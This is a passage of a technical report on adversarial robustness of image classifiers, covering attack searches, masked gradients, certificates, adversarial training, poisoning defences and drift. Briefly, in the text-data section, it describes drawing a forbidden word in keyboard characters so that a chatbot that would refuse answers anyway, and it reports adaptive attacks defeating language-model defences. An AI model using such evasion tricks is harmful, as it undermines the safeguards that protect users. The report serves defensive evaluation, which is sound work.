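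The second figure is the network's robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model gets right under every change in the perturbation set Δ. It equals one minus the worst-case error R_worst(f), and the difficult part of computing it is finding, for each input, the largest error that any allowed change can cause:

max over δ in Δ of ℓ(f(x + δ), y)

Worst-case perturbation testing looks for the allowed change to each input that most increases the model's loss. Researchers call this search the inner maximisation. The set of allowed changes, Δ, always includes making no change, so any input the model already gets wrong also counts as a failure in this test. Robust accuracy therefore can't be higher than ordinary accuracy.

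The result depends heavily on the size of Δ, so a robust accuracy figure means little without its perturbation set. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a small network design had a robust accuracy of 46.95% on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8 levels, and 11.48% with changes of up to 32.

### Worst-case and random changes of the same size

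Suppose a simplified launcher finder multiplies each of 1,000 pixel values by a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, adds up the results and answers "launcher" if the total is above zero. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and an opponent may move each by 0.05, or about 13 levels out of 255. The opponent lowers every pixel with a positive weight and raises every pixel with a negative one. All 1,000 changes then push the score the same way, and it falls by

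1,000 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 5

If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically moves by only

√1,000 × 0.1 × 0.05 ≈ 0.16

If a launcher normally scores 3, the opponent's change lowers its score to −2, so the model misses the launcher. The random change leaves the score close to 3.

This difference grows with the number of inputs. A colour crop of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and if the weights were all of equal size, the worst change would move the score 388 times as far as a typical random one. A model that copes well with sensor noise may therefore still fail against an attacker.

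### Stronger and stronger searches

In the linear model, the signs of the weights give the worst change directly. In a deep network, the effect of changing one pixel depends on the others, so the tester has to search for the worst change. Most searches use the gradient of the training loss L, as training does, but adjust the image instead of the model's parameters.

The simplest search is the gradient-sign method, which Vassilev and colleagues credit to Goodfellow and colleagues. It moves every pixel by the full allowance ε in the direction that raises the loss:

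δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

This finds the exact worst case for the linear model, but in a deep network the slope changes as the pixels change. The loss might rise as a pixel gets 3 levels brighter and then fall again, so a single jump of 8 levels would overshoot the peak.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues popularised in 2018, takes many small steps instead. The tester might move each pixel by 2 levels, recompute the gradient, pull back any pixel that has gone more than 8 levels from its original value, and repeat 10 or 50 times. Testers often run the search from several random starting points in case one run gets stuck.

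AutoAttack, released in 2020, combines four attacks and needs almost no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step sizes and use different loss functions. A third searches for the smallest change that alters the model's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, doesn't use gradients. It tries random square patches and keeps those that push the model closer to a wrong answer. An image counts as correct only if the model gets it right under all four attacks.

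A stronger search for perturbations can lower a model's measured robust accuracy a lot without any change to the model. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), models trained with one method had a robust accuracy of 51.31% under 50 steps of PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack. *RobustBench* reports that a large study found AutoAttack improved on almost all the evaluations in the original publications.

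A single harmful change is enough to show that the model fails on an image, but when a search finds none, a better search might still succeed. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on true robust accuracy. Testing also takes a lot of computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) notes that producing one altered image takes dozens of passes through the network, and its CIFAR experiments used only a quarter of the test images to save computation.

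These tests mostly assume an attacker with full access to the model, but keeping the model secret gives only limited protection. Vassilev and colleagues report that attackers who see only a model's answers can often fool it with fewer than 1,000 queries. Attackers can also build a substitute model, find altered inputs that fool it, and use those inputs on the real one.

### Defences that only blocked the search

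A defence can pass a gradient-based test by making the gradient useless. Suppose the developers multiply all of a model's class scores by 100, which changes neither its answers nor its true robust accuracy. A gap of 6 between two scores becomes a gap of 600, and the computer rounds the model's confidence to exactly 100%. The loss and its gradient are then zero, so the gradient-sign method has no direction in which to change the input.

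Rounding has a similar effect. If a defence rounds each pixel to the nearest multiple of 16 before the model sees it, a tiny change to the pixel usually makes no difference, so the gradient is again zero. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed how to get around such defences. The attacker runs the defence normally when checking the model's answer, but replaces the rounding with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. The approximation only has to give the search roughly the right direction.

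An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Vassilev and colleagues list several that succeeded. Carlini and Wagner bypassed 10 methods for detecting altered inputs, and Tramèr and colleagues later circumvented 13 published defences. Vassilev and colleagues conclude that the field has a history of publishing defences that were tested against weak attacks and then broken by stronger ones.

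Recent top-ranked models still have this problem. MeanSparse is an add-on that removes small variations in a trained model's internal features. RobustBench lists its scores under AutoAttack and under an attack adapted to MeanSparse. The first two rows below are for CIFAR-10, and the third is for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten.

| Original model | Original, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adaptive attack |
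|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Each time, the add-on appeared to improve the model by one to two points, but under the adaptive attack the modified model scored slightly worse than the original. The higher figures are still cited. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), for example, gives 75.28% as the best CIFAR-10 result.

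Adaptive attacks take an expert's time and, according to RobustBench's website, can't be standardised. The leaderboard so far as possible avoids needing them by only accepting models that have usable gradients, give the same answer every time and run no optimisation while classifying. If a contractor's defence breaks one of these rules, an agency should pay someone to attack that defence specifically rather than rely on a good AutoAttack score.

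### Certificates

The certificates for voting defences covered changes to the training data, but others cover changes to a model's input. The share of test inputs that the model gets right and that have such a certificate is a lower limit on its robust accuracy.

Randomised smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues put into its best-known form in 2019, obtains certificates by voting. The system makes thousands of copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Write p_A for the probability of the most common answer and p_B for that of the runner-up. The vote can't change as long as the total size of the opponent's change is below

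radius = (σ / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Size here means the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. If σ is 0.5 and the model answers "launcher" for 90% of the noisy copies and "no launcher" for 10%, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

The proof works because changing the image only moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies, and the new cloud overlaps heavily with the old one. In the worst case, a change of size 0.32 lowers the share of "launcher" answers from 90% to 74%. At 0.64 the share could fall to 50%, so "launcher" is no longer guaranteed to win the vote.

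A radius of 0.64 is small for a large picture. Within it, an opponent could move a single colour value by 163 levels out of 255, or every value in a 224 × 224 colour crop by less than half a level. Moving every value by 8 levels is a change of size 12.2, about 19 times the radius. Developers can get a larger radius by adding more noise, but the model then makes more mistakes.

Smoothing works with any classifier, including large ones for ImageNet photographs. Its guarantee covers the voting system, not the original model. Since the system estimates p_A and p_B from a sample, the guarantee holds only with high probability. Vassilev and colleagues add that smoothing typically certifies only some of the test inputs.

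Formal verification analyses the network's calculations directly instead of sampling. One approach tracks the range of values each unit could take. Suppose a unit computes 2a − 3b, where the allowed changes keep a between 1.0 and 1.2 and b between 0.5 and 0.7. Its value must then lie between −0.1 and 0.9. The verifier passes these ranges from layer to layer. If the lowest possible score for "launcher" is still above the highest possible score for "no launcher", no allowed change can alter the answer.

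The ranges are conservative because they allow combinations of values that could never occur together. They widen at every layer, and in a deep network they often become too wide to prove anything. Exact methods avoid this by checking cases separately. In many networks, a unit either passes its input on or outputs zero, so 30 units whose state is uncertain could produce about a billion cases. Vassilev and colleagues name computational cost and lack of scalability among the main limits of formal verification.

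One verified model on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 32.64% on CIFAR-10 under attack, and its developers proved that it is at least 32.24%. The true figure must lie between the two, which is a much more precise estimate than an attack alone can provide. But the model is a network of only five layers and classifies just 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly.

### Training on the worst case

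Adversarial training puts the search inside the training process. For each batch of images, the developers run an attack such as PGD against the current model, then train on the altered images with their correct labels. Formally, they choose the parameters θ to minimise

average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in Δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Madry and colleagues' model from 2018 has a robust accuracy of 44.04% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. The best results on RobustBench are now much higher. The CIFAR figures below are from April 2026, and the ImageNet figures are those Bunzel took from the leaderboard for a paper of July 2026:

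| Pictures | Largest change per value | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 levels | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 levels | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | 4 levels | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The ImageNet model uses MeanSparse, so its score may be slightly too high. Two papers report better results that were not on the leaderboard lists behind the table. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues, reports 74.97% for CIFAR-10. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% for ImageNet, using a model with a billion parameters trained on a billion images. Even with the best of these models, an attacker could cause an error on about a quarter of the pictures in CIFAR-10, which has only ten kinds of object.

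Much of the progress came from training on more data. The leading CIFAR-10 model trained on 300 million synthetic pictures in addition to the 50,000 real ones. When Wu and colleagues trained a model on real pictures alone, its robust accuracy under PGD was 56.9%. With a 90% synthetic mixture, robust accuracy rose to 73.8% and ordinary accuracy rose from 77.2% to 94.4%. An agency with a few dozen pictures of a rare launcher would struggle to add synthetic data this way, since the model that generates the pictures also needs good examples.

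Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. Bunzel compared the 186 robust models on RobustBench with ordinary ones. Where he had an accuracy figure for an ordinary model with exactly the same network design, the robust models were on average 7.9 points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 14.0 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 points on ImageNet. The CIFAR figures are for changes of up to 8 levels. These averages are rough because they include old models and because the ordinary models' figures come from various papers with different training methods. The gap has narrowed, but Bunzel found no robust model that matched the best ordinary model on any of the RobustBench lists.

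A possible reason is visible in the linear model. A typical launcher scores 3, so each of the 1,000 pixels contributes 0.003 on average, but an opponent can move each contribution by 0.005. Halving all the weights would not help, because it would halve both numbers. To resist the opponent, the model has to ignore pixels whose evidence the opponent can outweigh, even though that evidence was useful on ordinary crops.

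Training also takes far longer. A 10-step attack adds ten gradient calculations to every update, so each update takes roughly eleven times as much computation as an ordinary one. Wu and colleagues went from 71.31% to 74.97% by using a model about three times as large and training it for five times as many passes.

Developers can avoid most of this computation by using a one-step attack in training, but the model may then learn to defeat only that attack. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* includes two one-step methods whose models were 80.23% and 61.65% accurate on ordinary pictures and 0.00% accurate under AutoAttack, with changes of up to 12 levels. Someone who checked only ordinary accuracy would not have noticed the collapse. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that collapsed in half its runs.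 With an added safeguard, none of four runs collapsed, and robust accuracy averaged 50.45%, about the same as with slower training on the same small network.

### Text, software and physical objects

For pictures, limiting the change in each pixel value to 8 levels is a convenient proxy for a change that a person would barely notice. Other inputs need a different perturbation set.

For text, testers might allow synonyms, but a 20-word message has about 95 trillion versions if each word can stay as it is or become one of four synonyms. Gradients are also a weaker guide, as they are in trigger inversion for text. The larger difficulty is deciding which changes preserve the meaning. Vassilev and colleagues mention an attack that draws a forbidden word as a picture made of keyboard characters. A chatbot that refuses a request containing the plain word may answer one containing the drawing, which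 has the same meaning but wouldn't be in any list of synonyms.

Adaptive attacks matter here too: *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that they defeated most of the published language-model defences its authors tested.

In cyber defence, an altered malicious program still has to work, so an attacker can add harmless code but can't remove the part that does the damage. Similarly, changing one feature of network traffic often changes others. Vassilev and colleagues cite two studies that found that attacks designed for images produce impossible inputs when applied to such data. A test that counts errors on those inputs makes the detector look worse than it is. In *Robustness of Machine Learning Systems*, a review of defences in the cyber domain, Brink, van Stijn and colleagues raise the opposite problem, that developers can't know all the attacks their model will meet. They recommend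 repeating adversarial training periodically with newly discovered examples.

A physical object has to fool the model from several distances and angles and in different light. An opponent who wants to paint a pattern p on a launcher's cover would look for the one that maximises

average over viewing conditions t of L(f(t(x, p)), "launcher")

where t(x, p) is the picture of the painted launcher under conditions t. This is a worst case over patterns but an average over conditions, because the opponent controls the paint and not the satellite's position. The change may also be obvious to a person, such as black and white stickers on a road sign.

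Real attackers may not use optimised patterns. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages. Among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made with simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring. Blurring can easily change a pixel by more than 8 levels, so high robust accuracy under the usual limit would be little evidence that a model can withstand it.

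### Adversarial training against poisoned data

Researchers have also proposed adversarial training as a defence against poisoning. Tao and colleagues gave a theoretical argument for this in *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021). Suppose an opponent changes each training image x by at most ε to produce x′, but leaves its correct label y alone. The goal is to lower the model's accuracy on clean images. The original image is then also within ε of the poisoned one, so

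L(f(x), y) ≤ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(f(x′ + δ), y)

The developers see only x′, but the search around x′ includes the original x. Adversarial training on the poisoned data minimises the average of the right-hand side, which lowers an upper bound on the loss for the original data. Tao and colleagues reported that the defence recovered much of the lost accuracy and withstood six practical attacks.

The argument holds only if the labels are true and the opponent stays within the limit used in training. It doesn't cover the 100 crops planted in the launcher finder's archive, which had false labels and a tarpaulin that changed many pixels by far more than 8 levels. A low loss on clean images doesn't rule out a backdoor. This training would also reduce ordinary accuracy, as it usually does, whether or not anyone had poisoned the developers' data.

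Geiping and colleagues, in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021), adapted adversarial training to defend against poisoning. Their method repeatedly simulates poisoning attacks during training. It picks some images in a batch as targets, alters others so that training on them would make the model misclassify the targets, and then trains on the altered images and the targets with their correct labels. This gradually makes the model less sensitive to such poison. They reported that the method worked against both targeted errors and backdoors, withstood adaptive attacks, and lost less accuracy for the protection it gave than ordinary adversarial training or differentially private training.

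That is broader protection than Tao and colleagues' argument provides, but the evidence for it is experimental. The method prepares the model for the kinds of poison its developers simulate, and unlike a certified vote among separately trained models, it can't rule out a better attack. Simulating poison also adds computation to every stage of training.

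## Does passing a worst-case test protect a model against drift?

Passing a worst-case test protects a model against drift up to a point. There is a proof that a model's error under the worst small change to each input is also its error under the worst small drift, even though the test changes inputs one at a time and drift changes their whole distribution.

### A guarantee against small drifts

Take the launcher finder's training distribution P and let every crop move by at most ε, which might mean 8 brightness levels for each pixel value. Each crop can change in its own way, but it keeps its correct answer. The moved crops form a new distribution Q. Call Q reachable if crops from P can be turned into it under this limit. Then

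average over P of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of ℓ(f(x + δ), y) ] = max over reachable Q of R_Q(f)

The left side is R_worst(f), which the worst-case test is meant to measure. The right side is the highest error that any reachable drift can cause.

The proof has two steps. First, making the most harmful allowed change to every crop produces a reachable distribution. The error on it equals the left side, so the right side is at least as large. Second, each crop in any reachable distribution lies within ε of an original, so its loss can't exceed the worst loss within ε of that original. Averaged over all crops, the error can't exceed the left side, so the right side can't be larger than the left.

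The equality holds under mild conditions. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) proves it when inputs have a bounded range, as pixel values do, and the loss takes the higher value wherever it jumps. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) covers losses with finitely many values, such as a count of errors. Pydi and Jog examine the finer technical conditions in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022). Because of this equality, adversarial training is a form of distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the worst loss over a set of distributions instead of the loss on one. Tao and colleagues' bound for poisoned data, in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, relies on the same equality.

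The strongest argument for worst-case testing as a protection against drift is that a worst-case result would cover every change within a set limit, so nobody would have to predict which one was coming. The best CIFAR-10 model on the RobustBench leaderboard has a robust accuracy of 73.71% against changes of up to 8 levels. If that figure were exact, the model's error could not exceed 26.29% under any drift that stays within 8 levels, whether the cause was an ageing sensor, a slightly yellowed lens or mild image compression.

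In practice the guarantee is weaker. Testing with attacks gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, so a guarantee needs a certificate. The 26.29% limit on error is also about four times the model's ordinary error of 6.32%, because it allows for the worst change to each picture separately. An ageing sensor changes all pictures in much the same way, and that change is not selected to do the most harm.

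Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, built a training method on a related idea. They limited the average cost of moving the inputs instead of the distance each one may move, so a few inputs can move far if most stay put. During training, the method looks for the changed input z that maximises

ℓ(f(z), y) − γ · c(z, x)

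where c(z, x) is the cost of changing x into z, for example the squared distance, and γ is the price per unit of cost. If the network is smooth and the price is high enough, this search has a single peak that gradient steps can find, and the method gives a certified limit on the worst loss. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as usual. A high price keeps the changes small, though, and Sinha and colleagues claim guarantees only for "small to moderate" amounts of robustness.

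### How far is a brighter picture?

The guarantee covers very little of what weather and new equipment do to a picture. In the smoothing example, the certified radius was 0.64. Making all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour crop one level brighter, out of 255, is a move of

√150,528 × 1/255 ≈ 1.5

That is more than twice the certified radius, and no analyst would see the difference. Here are some other changes to the same crop:

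| Change | Total size | Within a radius of 0.64? | Within 8 levels per value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value 1 level brighter | 1.5 | No | Yes |
| Every value 8 levels brighter | 12.2 | No | Yes |
| Every value 20 levels brighter | 30.4 | No | No |
| A sharp vertical edge moves sideways by one pixel | 15.2 | No | No |
| Snow makes half the values 100 levels brighter | 108 | No | No |

(The edge runs from top to bottom and separates areas 150 levels apart.) A model may well cope with all of these changes, but the certificate doesn't establish that it will. The moving edge shows why viewpoint is such a problem for this kind of guarantee. If the camera shifts by a single pixel, the values along every edge in the picture can change by far more than 8 levels, and a new sensor angle changes nearly everything in the picture.

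Other drifts lie outside the set however large ε is. Every crop keeps its correct label when it moves, so if half the crops in P show launchers, half in every reachable distribution do too. The guarantee therefore does not cover label shift, even a fall in the share of launchers from 50% to 49%. It also does not cover concept shift or new classes.

A worst-case test usually doesn't cover even a change in the mix of familiar inputs. When the launcher finder moves from an archive with 5% snow to a region with 60%, every picture may look familiar. But turning one distribution into the other would mean changing 55% of the crops from desert to snow, and each of those changes is much larger than the test allows.

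Widening the set weakens the limit on error. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* also covers a set in which a small share of inputs may change by any amount while the rest move only slightly. The worst-case error rate over that set is the worst-case error from the slight moves alone plus the share that changes freely. Letting 55% of the crops change freely would give a limit of at least 4.35% + 55%, or about 59%, which is as uninformative as the limit from Ben-David and colleagues.

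### Does robustness carry over to natural changes?

A model could still gain more from adversarial training than anyone can prove. Testing this requires pictures that changed for ordinary reasons.

The largest early comparison is *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020). They tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Developers had tried to make 86 of the models more robust through adversarial training, special data augmentation or changes to the network, and 30 were trained on much more data than usual. Some conditions used artificial changes such as noise, simulated fog and PGD attacks. Others used unmodified pictures from new sources, including the ImageNet replication by Recht and colleagues.

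Models' resistance to attacks was practically useless for predicting their effective robustness (accuracy beyond what the line predicts) on the replicated ImageNet pictures, with a correlation of −0.05. For resistance to artificial corruptions such as noise and blur, the correlation was 0.24.

Training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that helped across several natural shifts, and it helped only slightly. In the best case on the replicated pictures, a model trained on 300 million extra images lost 7.5 points instead of the 8.6 predicted from the trend. Another network trained on the same images showed no benefit.

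Adversarial training did help with some changes. One test used short runs of video and scored each model on the worst of the neighbouring frames, which look almost identical to a person. This is close to the kind of small change that the equality covers. Adversarially trained models also did well on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects. The last column below compares a model with its ordinary counterpart:

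| Test | Effective robustness | Accuracy compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Video frames, ImageNet-Vid-Robust (average) | +6.7 points | −8.5 points |
| Video frames, YTBB-Robust (average) | +4.9 points | −0.7 points |
| Renditions, ImageNet-R (one model) | +22.7 points | +5.7 points |

On video, the adversarially trained models lost less accuracy than the trend predicted, but they started so much lower that they still ended up less accurate than the ordinary model. The gain on renditions is real, but the model that achieved it also had a modified network, so adversarial training may not explain all of it.

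Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, tested 706 models, nearly all of them built to resist attacks, on 23 shifts in the data. The shifts included new collections of pictures and 15 artificial corruptions, such as fog, snow, blur and noise, at five strengths each. They measured both ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack. These are four of their CIFAR-10 models:

| Model | Accuracy, familiar data | Accuracy, shifted data | Robust accuracy, familiar data | Robust accuracy, shifted data |
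|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARD-Deck, built for corrupted pictures | 96.5% | 83.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| PLAT, built for corrupted pictures | 94.7% | 80.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Highest robust accuracy in the benchmark | 93.2% | 76.0% | 70.7% | 44.4% |
| Basic adversarial training | 83.4% | 64.6% | 49.4% | 30.2% |

An agency that chose by worst-case score would have ranked CARD-Deck and PLAT last, although they were the most accurate on shifted data and lost the least accuracy when the data changed. The comparison favours them somewhat, because half the weight in the shifted score comes from the corruptions they were designed for. But it still shows that a model can handle shifted pictures well even if it has almost no resistance to attack.

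Resistance to attack also weakens under drift. Robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 points for CIFAR-10 models and 27 points for ImageNet models, all trained against attacks that could change each pixel value only by a limited amount. For most shifts, robust accuracy after the shift rose roughly in a straight line with robust accuracy before it. Li and colleagues extended that line to a hypothetical model with perfect robust accuracy on familiar data, and estimated that it would reach about 66% on shifted CIFAR-10 data and 43% on shifted ImageNet data. These estimates are speculative because they extend the line far beyond the data, but the slope is also discouraging. For fog on ImageNet, 10 more points of robust accuracy on clear pictures came with only about one more point in fog.

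The average drop in robustness can hide much larger drops in some models. Random noise lowered the typical CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy by 9 points, but a model trained with one well-regarded method lost 46. A launcher finder that passed its worst-case test in the laboratory could therefore lose most of its protection when it starts receiving images from a noisier sensor, and a test on clean archive crops would not reveal the loss.

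Adversarial training has one clear benefit for anyone choosing among models: it can make accuracy on ordinary held-out data a better guide to accuracy on noisy pictures. Miller and colleagues had found that the relation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on shifted data broke down when the shift was random noise. Li and colleagues found that the relation largely returned among adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, with R² rising from nearly 0 to about 0.8. (The two groups plotted accuracy on different scales, so the figures aren't fully comparable.) This is probably because adversarial training makes accuracy on noisy pictures less erratic.

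*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) compared 55 ImageNet models and reported a trade-off between resistance to attacks and robustness to natural changes among models with the same network design. It also found that pretraining on more data improved robustness to natural changes.

### Why a robust model may lean on the background

Adversarial training can also make a model more dependent on shortcuts. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) explained this with a simple linear model in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*. The same reasoning applies to a launcher finder with two features, the shape of the object and the type of ground. In the archive, both features equal +1 when there is a launcher. One model uses only the shape, and another averages the two features. Both answer "launcher" when the score is above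 zero.

| Situation | Score from shape only | Score from shape and ground |
|---|---|---|
| Launcher on the usual ground | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Same, after the worst attack of total size 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Same, after an attack that moves each feature by 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Launcher on unfamiliar ground (ground feature = −1) | 1.00 | 0.00 |

If the attack has a fixed total size, the opponent must divide it between the launcher's shape and the ground, so a model that uses both is harder to fool. Adversarial training then encourages the model to rely on the ground, and when the launcher moves to new terrain, the model does no better than chance. If the limit applies to each feature separately, the opponent can attack both in full, and using the ground offers no advantage. Moayeri and colleagues showed that a shortcut feature like the ground can still help under this limit when it varies over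 a much larger range than the genuine features, because the allowed change then barely affects it.

The experiments checked this on 20 adversarially trained networks, half trained against image changes limited in total size and half against changes limited at each pixel. One test pasted objects onto backgrounds from the same class or from random classes. Random backgrounds reduced accuracy more than they did for ordinary networks in nine of the ten models trained with the total-size limit, but in only five of the ten trained with the per-pixel limit. In the most striking case, accuracy fell by 18.9% of its original value, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary network.

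Waterbirds, a test set by Sagawa and colleagues, gave a similar result. In 95% of its training pictures, land birds appear over land and water birds over water. All ten total-size models and six of the ten pixel-limit models had a larger accuracy gap between matched and mismatched pictures than ordinary networks did. This is good evidence of a side effect when the limit is on total size. For the limit on each pixel value, which most of the leaderboard results use, five or six out of ten is close to what chance would give.

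Moayeri and colleagues also tested the networks on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects taken in people's homes, from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. The adversarially trained networks kept a smaller share of their ImageNet accuracy on ObjectNet than ordinary networks did. With noise and blur, which leave the background in place, they kept about the same share as ordinary networks. The ObjectNet comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because less accurate models tend to keep a smaller share anyway. On the line that Recht and colleagues found between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on their new photographs, a model with 76% accuracy keeps 84% of it and a model with 60% accuracy keeps only 77%, even if both were trained the same way.

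### Robust features as a starting point

The most encouraging evidence concerns teams that retrain. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, took ordinary and adversarially trained ImageNet networks and adapted them to 12 other image tasks. They either trained only a new final layer or retrained the whole network. The table gives accuracy on four of the tasks, with the adversarially trained network first in each pair:

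| New task | New final layer only | Whole network retrained |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.5% vs 81.3% | 98.7% vs 97.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.2% vs 60.1% | 89.2% vs 86.2% |
| Aircraft types | 44.2% vs 38.5% | 86.3% vs 86.2% |
| Scenes | 58.8% vs 56.0% | 65.0% vs 63.9% |

The adversarially trained networks matched or beat the ordinary ones on all 12 tasks, even though they were less accurate on ImageNet. One explanation is that adversarial training makes a network less likely to use faint patterns that people can't see, and that the remaining features are useful for more tasks.

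Most of the advantage disappeared when Salman and colleagues retrained the whole network, as a team with enough labelled data would. The gains were largest on the CIFAR datasets, whose images are tiny. Strong adversarial training worked best there, while most other tasks needed a much milder version, probably because they depend on finer detail. A satellite crop in which the launcher covers only a few dozen pixels may also depend on fine detail.

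All these networks were also trained on labelled examples of the new task, so the study is relevant to an agency that has labelled pictures from a new region and wants a good network to start from. It doesn't show that an adversarially trained launcher finder would do better in its first snowy week, before anyone has labelled the new pictures.

### A worst case over named groups

The idea of preparing for the worst can work better against drift if the set contains the right changes. Sagawa and colleagues (2020) divided the training data into named groups and trained for the worst one:

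choose θ to minimise the largest average loss in any group g

One way to do this is to give more weight, at each training step, to the group with the highest current loss. Suppose the launcher finder's developers name two groups, desert and snow, and can choose between two models:

| | Model A, lowest average error | Model B, lowest worst-group error |
|---|---|---|
| Error on desert | 3% | 6% |
| Error on snow | 30% | 12% |
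| Error on the archive (5% snow) | 4.35% | 6.3% |
| Error in the new region (60% snow) | 19.2% | 9.6% |

The figures for model B are invented, but the guarantee is general. The overall error is a weighted average of the group errors, so no mixture of desert and snow can raise model B's error above 12%, provided that each group stays the same. This guarantee therefore covers the change in mix that the per-pixel guarantee excludes. If the developers split each kind of ground into crops with and without a launcher, the guarantee also covers a change in how common launchers are.

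A worst-case guarantee requires someone to name the groups in advance and collect enough examples of each. If 5% of its 8,000 training crops show snow, the launcher finder has only about 400 snow crops to learn from. The guarantee also doesn't cover mud, or snow seen through a new sensor.

Methods designed for wholly new conditions have a weaker record. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) studied domain generalisation, in which developers train a model on several known settings and test it on one it has never seen. Taori and colleagues report that ordinary training matched or beat all eight specialised methods in the comparison. This doesn't contradict the arithmetic for named groups, because a new setting is more than a new mixture of old ones. But it means a contractor offering a special training method for unknown conditions should have to show that it beats ordinary training on the agency's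 own data.

### Tests with realistic changes

A test for drift should include the changes that drift is likely to bring. Developers can simulate some of them by adding fog, snow or blur to archive pictures, but these are imperfect substitutes. Taori and colleagues found that accuracy under some simulated changes, such as blur and changed brightness, tracked accuracy on newly collected pictures better than accuracy under attack did. But models trained on blurred or brightened pictures gained little on the new pictures, so a good score on a simulated change may mostly reflect training on that change.

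Real photographs are better evidence. *OOD-CV* (2021) groups them by what has changed, such as the object's shape, texture or surroundings, or the weather, and uses them to test classification, object detection and pose estimation. The developers of a launcher finder could likewise build separate test sets for winter, a new viewing angle and a new sensor. If the score fell only on the winter set, they would know to collect more winter photographs.

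Each set should also include changes of several strengths. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) warns that a model, even a large pretrained one, may cope with one level of shift but fail at a slightly stronger one. Shaya's radar networks lost accuracy steadily as the viewing angle moved from 15 to 45 degrees off, so a test at 15 degrees alone would have greatly overstated their accuracy at wider angles.

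A test built only from pictures that a model gets wrong is tied to that model. ImageNet-A, for example, consists of natural photographs that one network, a ResNet-50, misclassified. Among models slightly more accurate than that network, each extra point of accuracy on ordinary ImageNet came with a gain of at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. A collection of past errors is useful for checking whether they have been fixed, but it can't estimate future error rates.

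For large pretrained models, the evidence favours varied training data over worst-case training as a source of robustness. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* cites a finding that CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures from the web, owes its robustness mainly to the diversity of its training data. But more data isn't reliably enough either, as the pathology and radar results from 2026 showed. Those tests used realistic changes in scanner, scene and viewpoint, but they didn't compare adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The studies that did, from 2020 to 2023, used everyday photographs, so they are only indirect evidence about satellite or radar images.

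### Finding fragile features

Defenders of worst-case testing can reply that its main use is diagnosis. If an invisible change to a picture flips the model's answer from "launcher" to "no launcher", the model must be using evidence that an analyst would not trust, and evidence that is so easily disturbed may also fail when the sensor changes. Searching for such a change takes less time and work than waiting for winter and labelling a thousand new pictures, and it gives engineers an example to study.

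Passing a worst-case test is harder to interpret than failing one. Moayeri and colleagues trained networks on pictures with a slight red tint for half the classes and a slight green tint for the others, which gave the networks a false clue to the class. The more consistently the tint matched the class in training, the more accurate the networks were under attack, as long as the test pictures had the same tints. Relying on a shortcut can therefore raise a worst-case score. If the tints had changed in deployment, the networks with the best scores would probably have lost the most accuracy.

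Testers can get more from the search by limiting which parts of the input it can change, an option Sinha and colleagues note that their framework allows. For the launcher finder, a tester could let the search alter only the ground around the vehicle. If a small change to the ground flips the answer, the developers learn before deployment that the model depends on the background, and they can collect images of launchers on other terrain. If the search finds nothing, the model may still depend on the ground, because real snow is a much larger change than the search tried. Pasting the same launchers onto photographs of snowy ground would test that directly.

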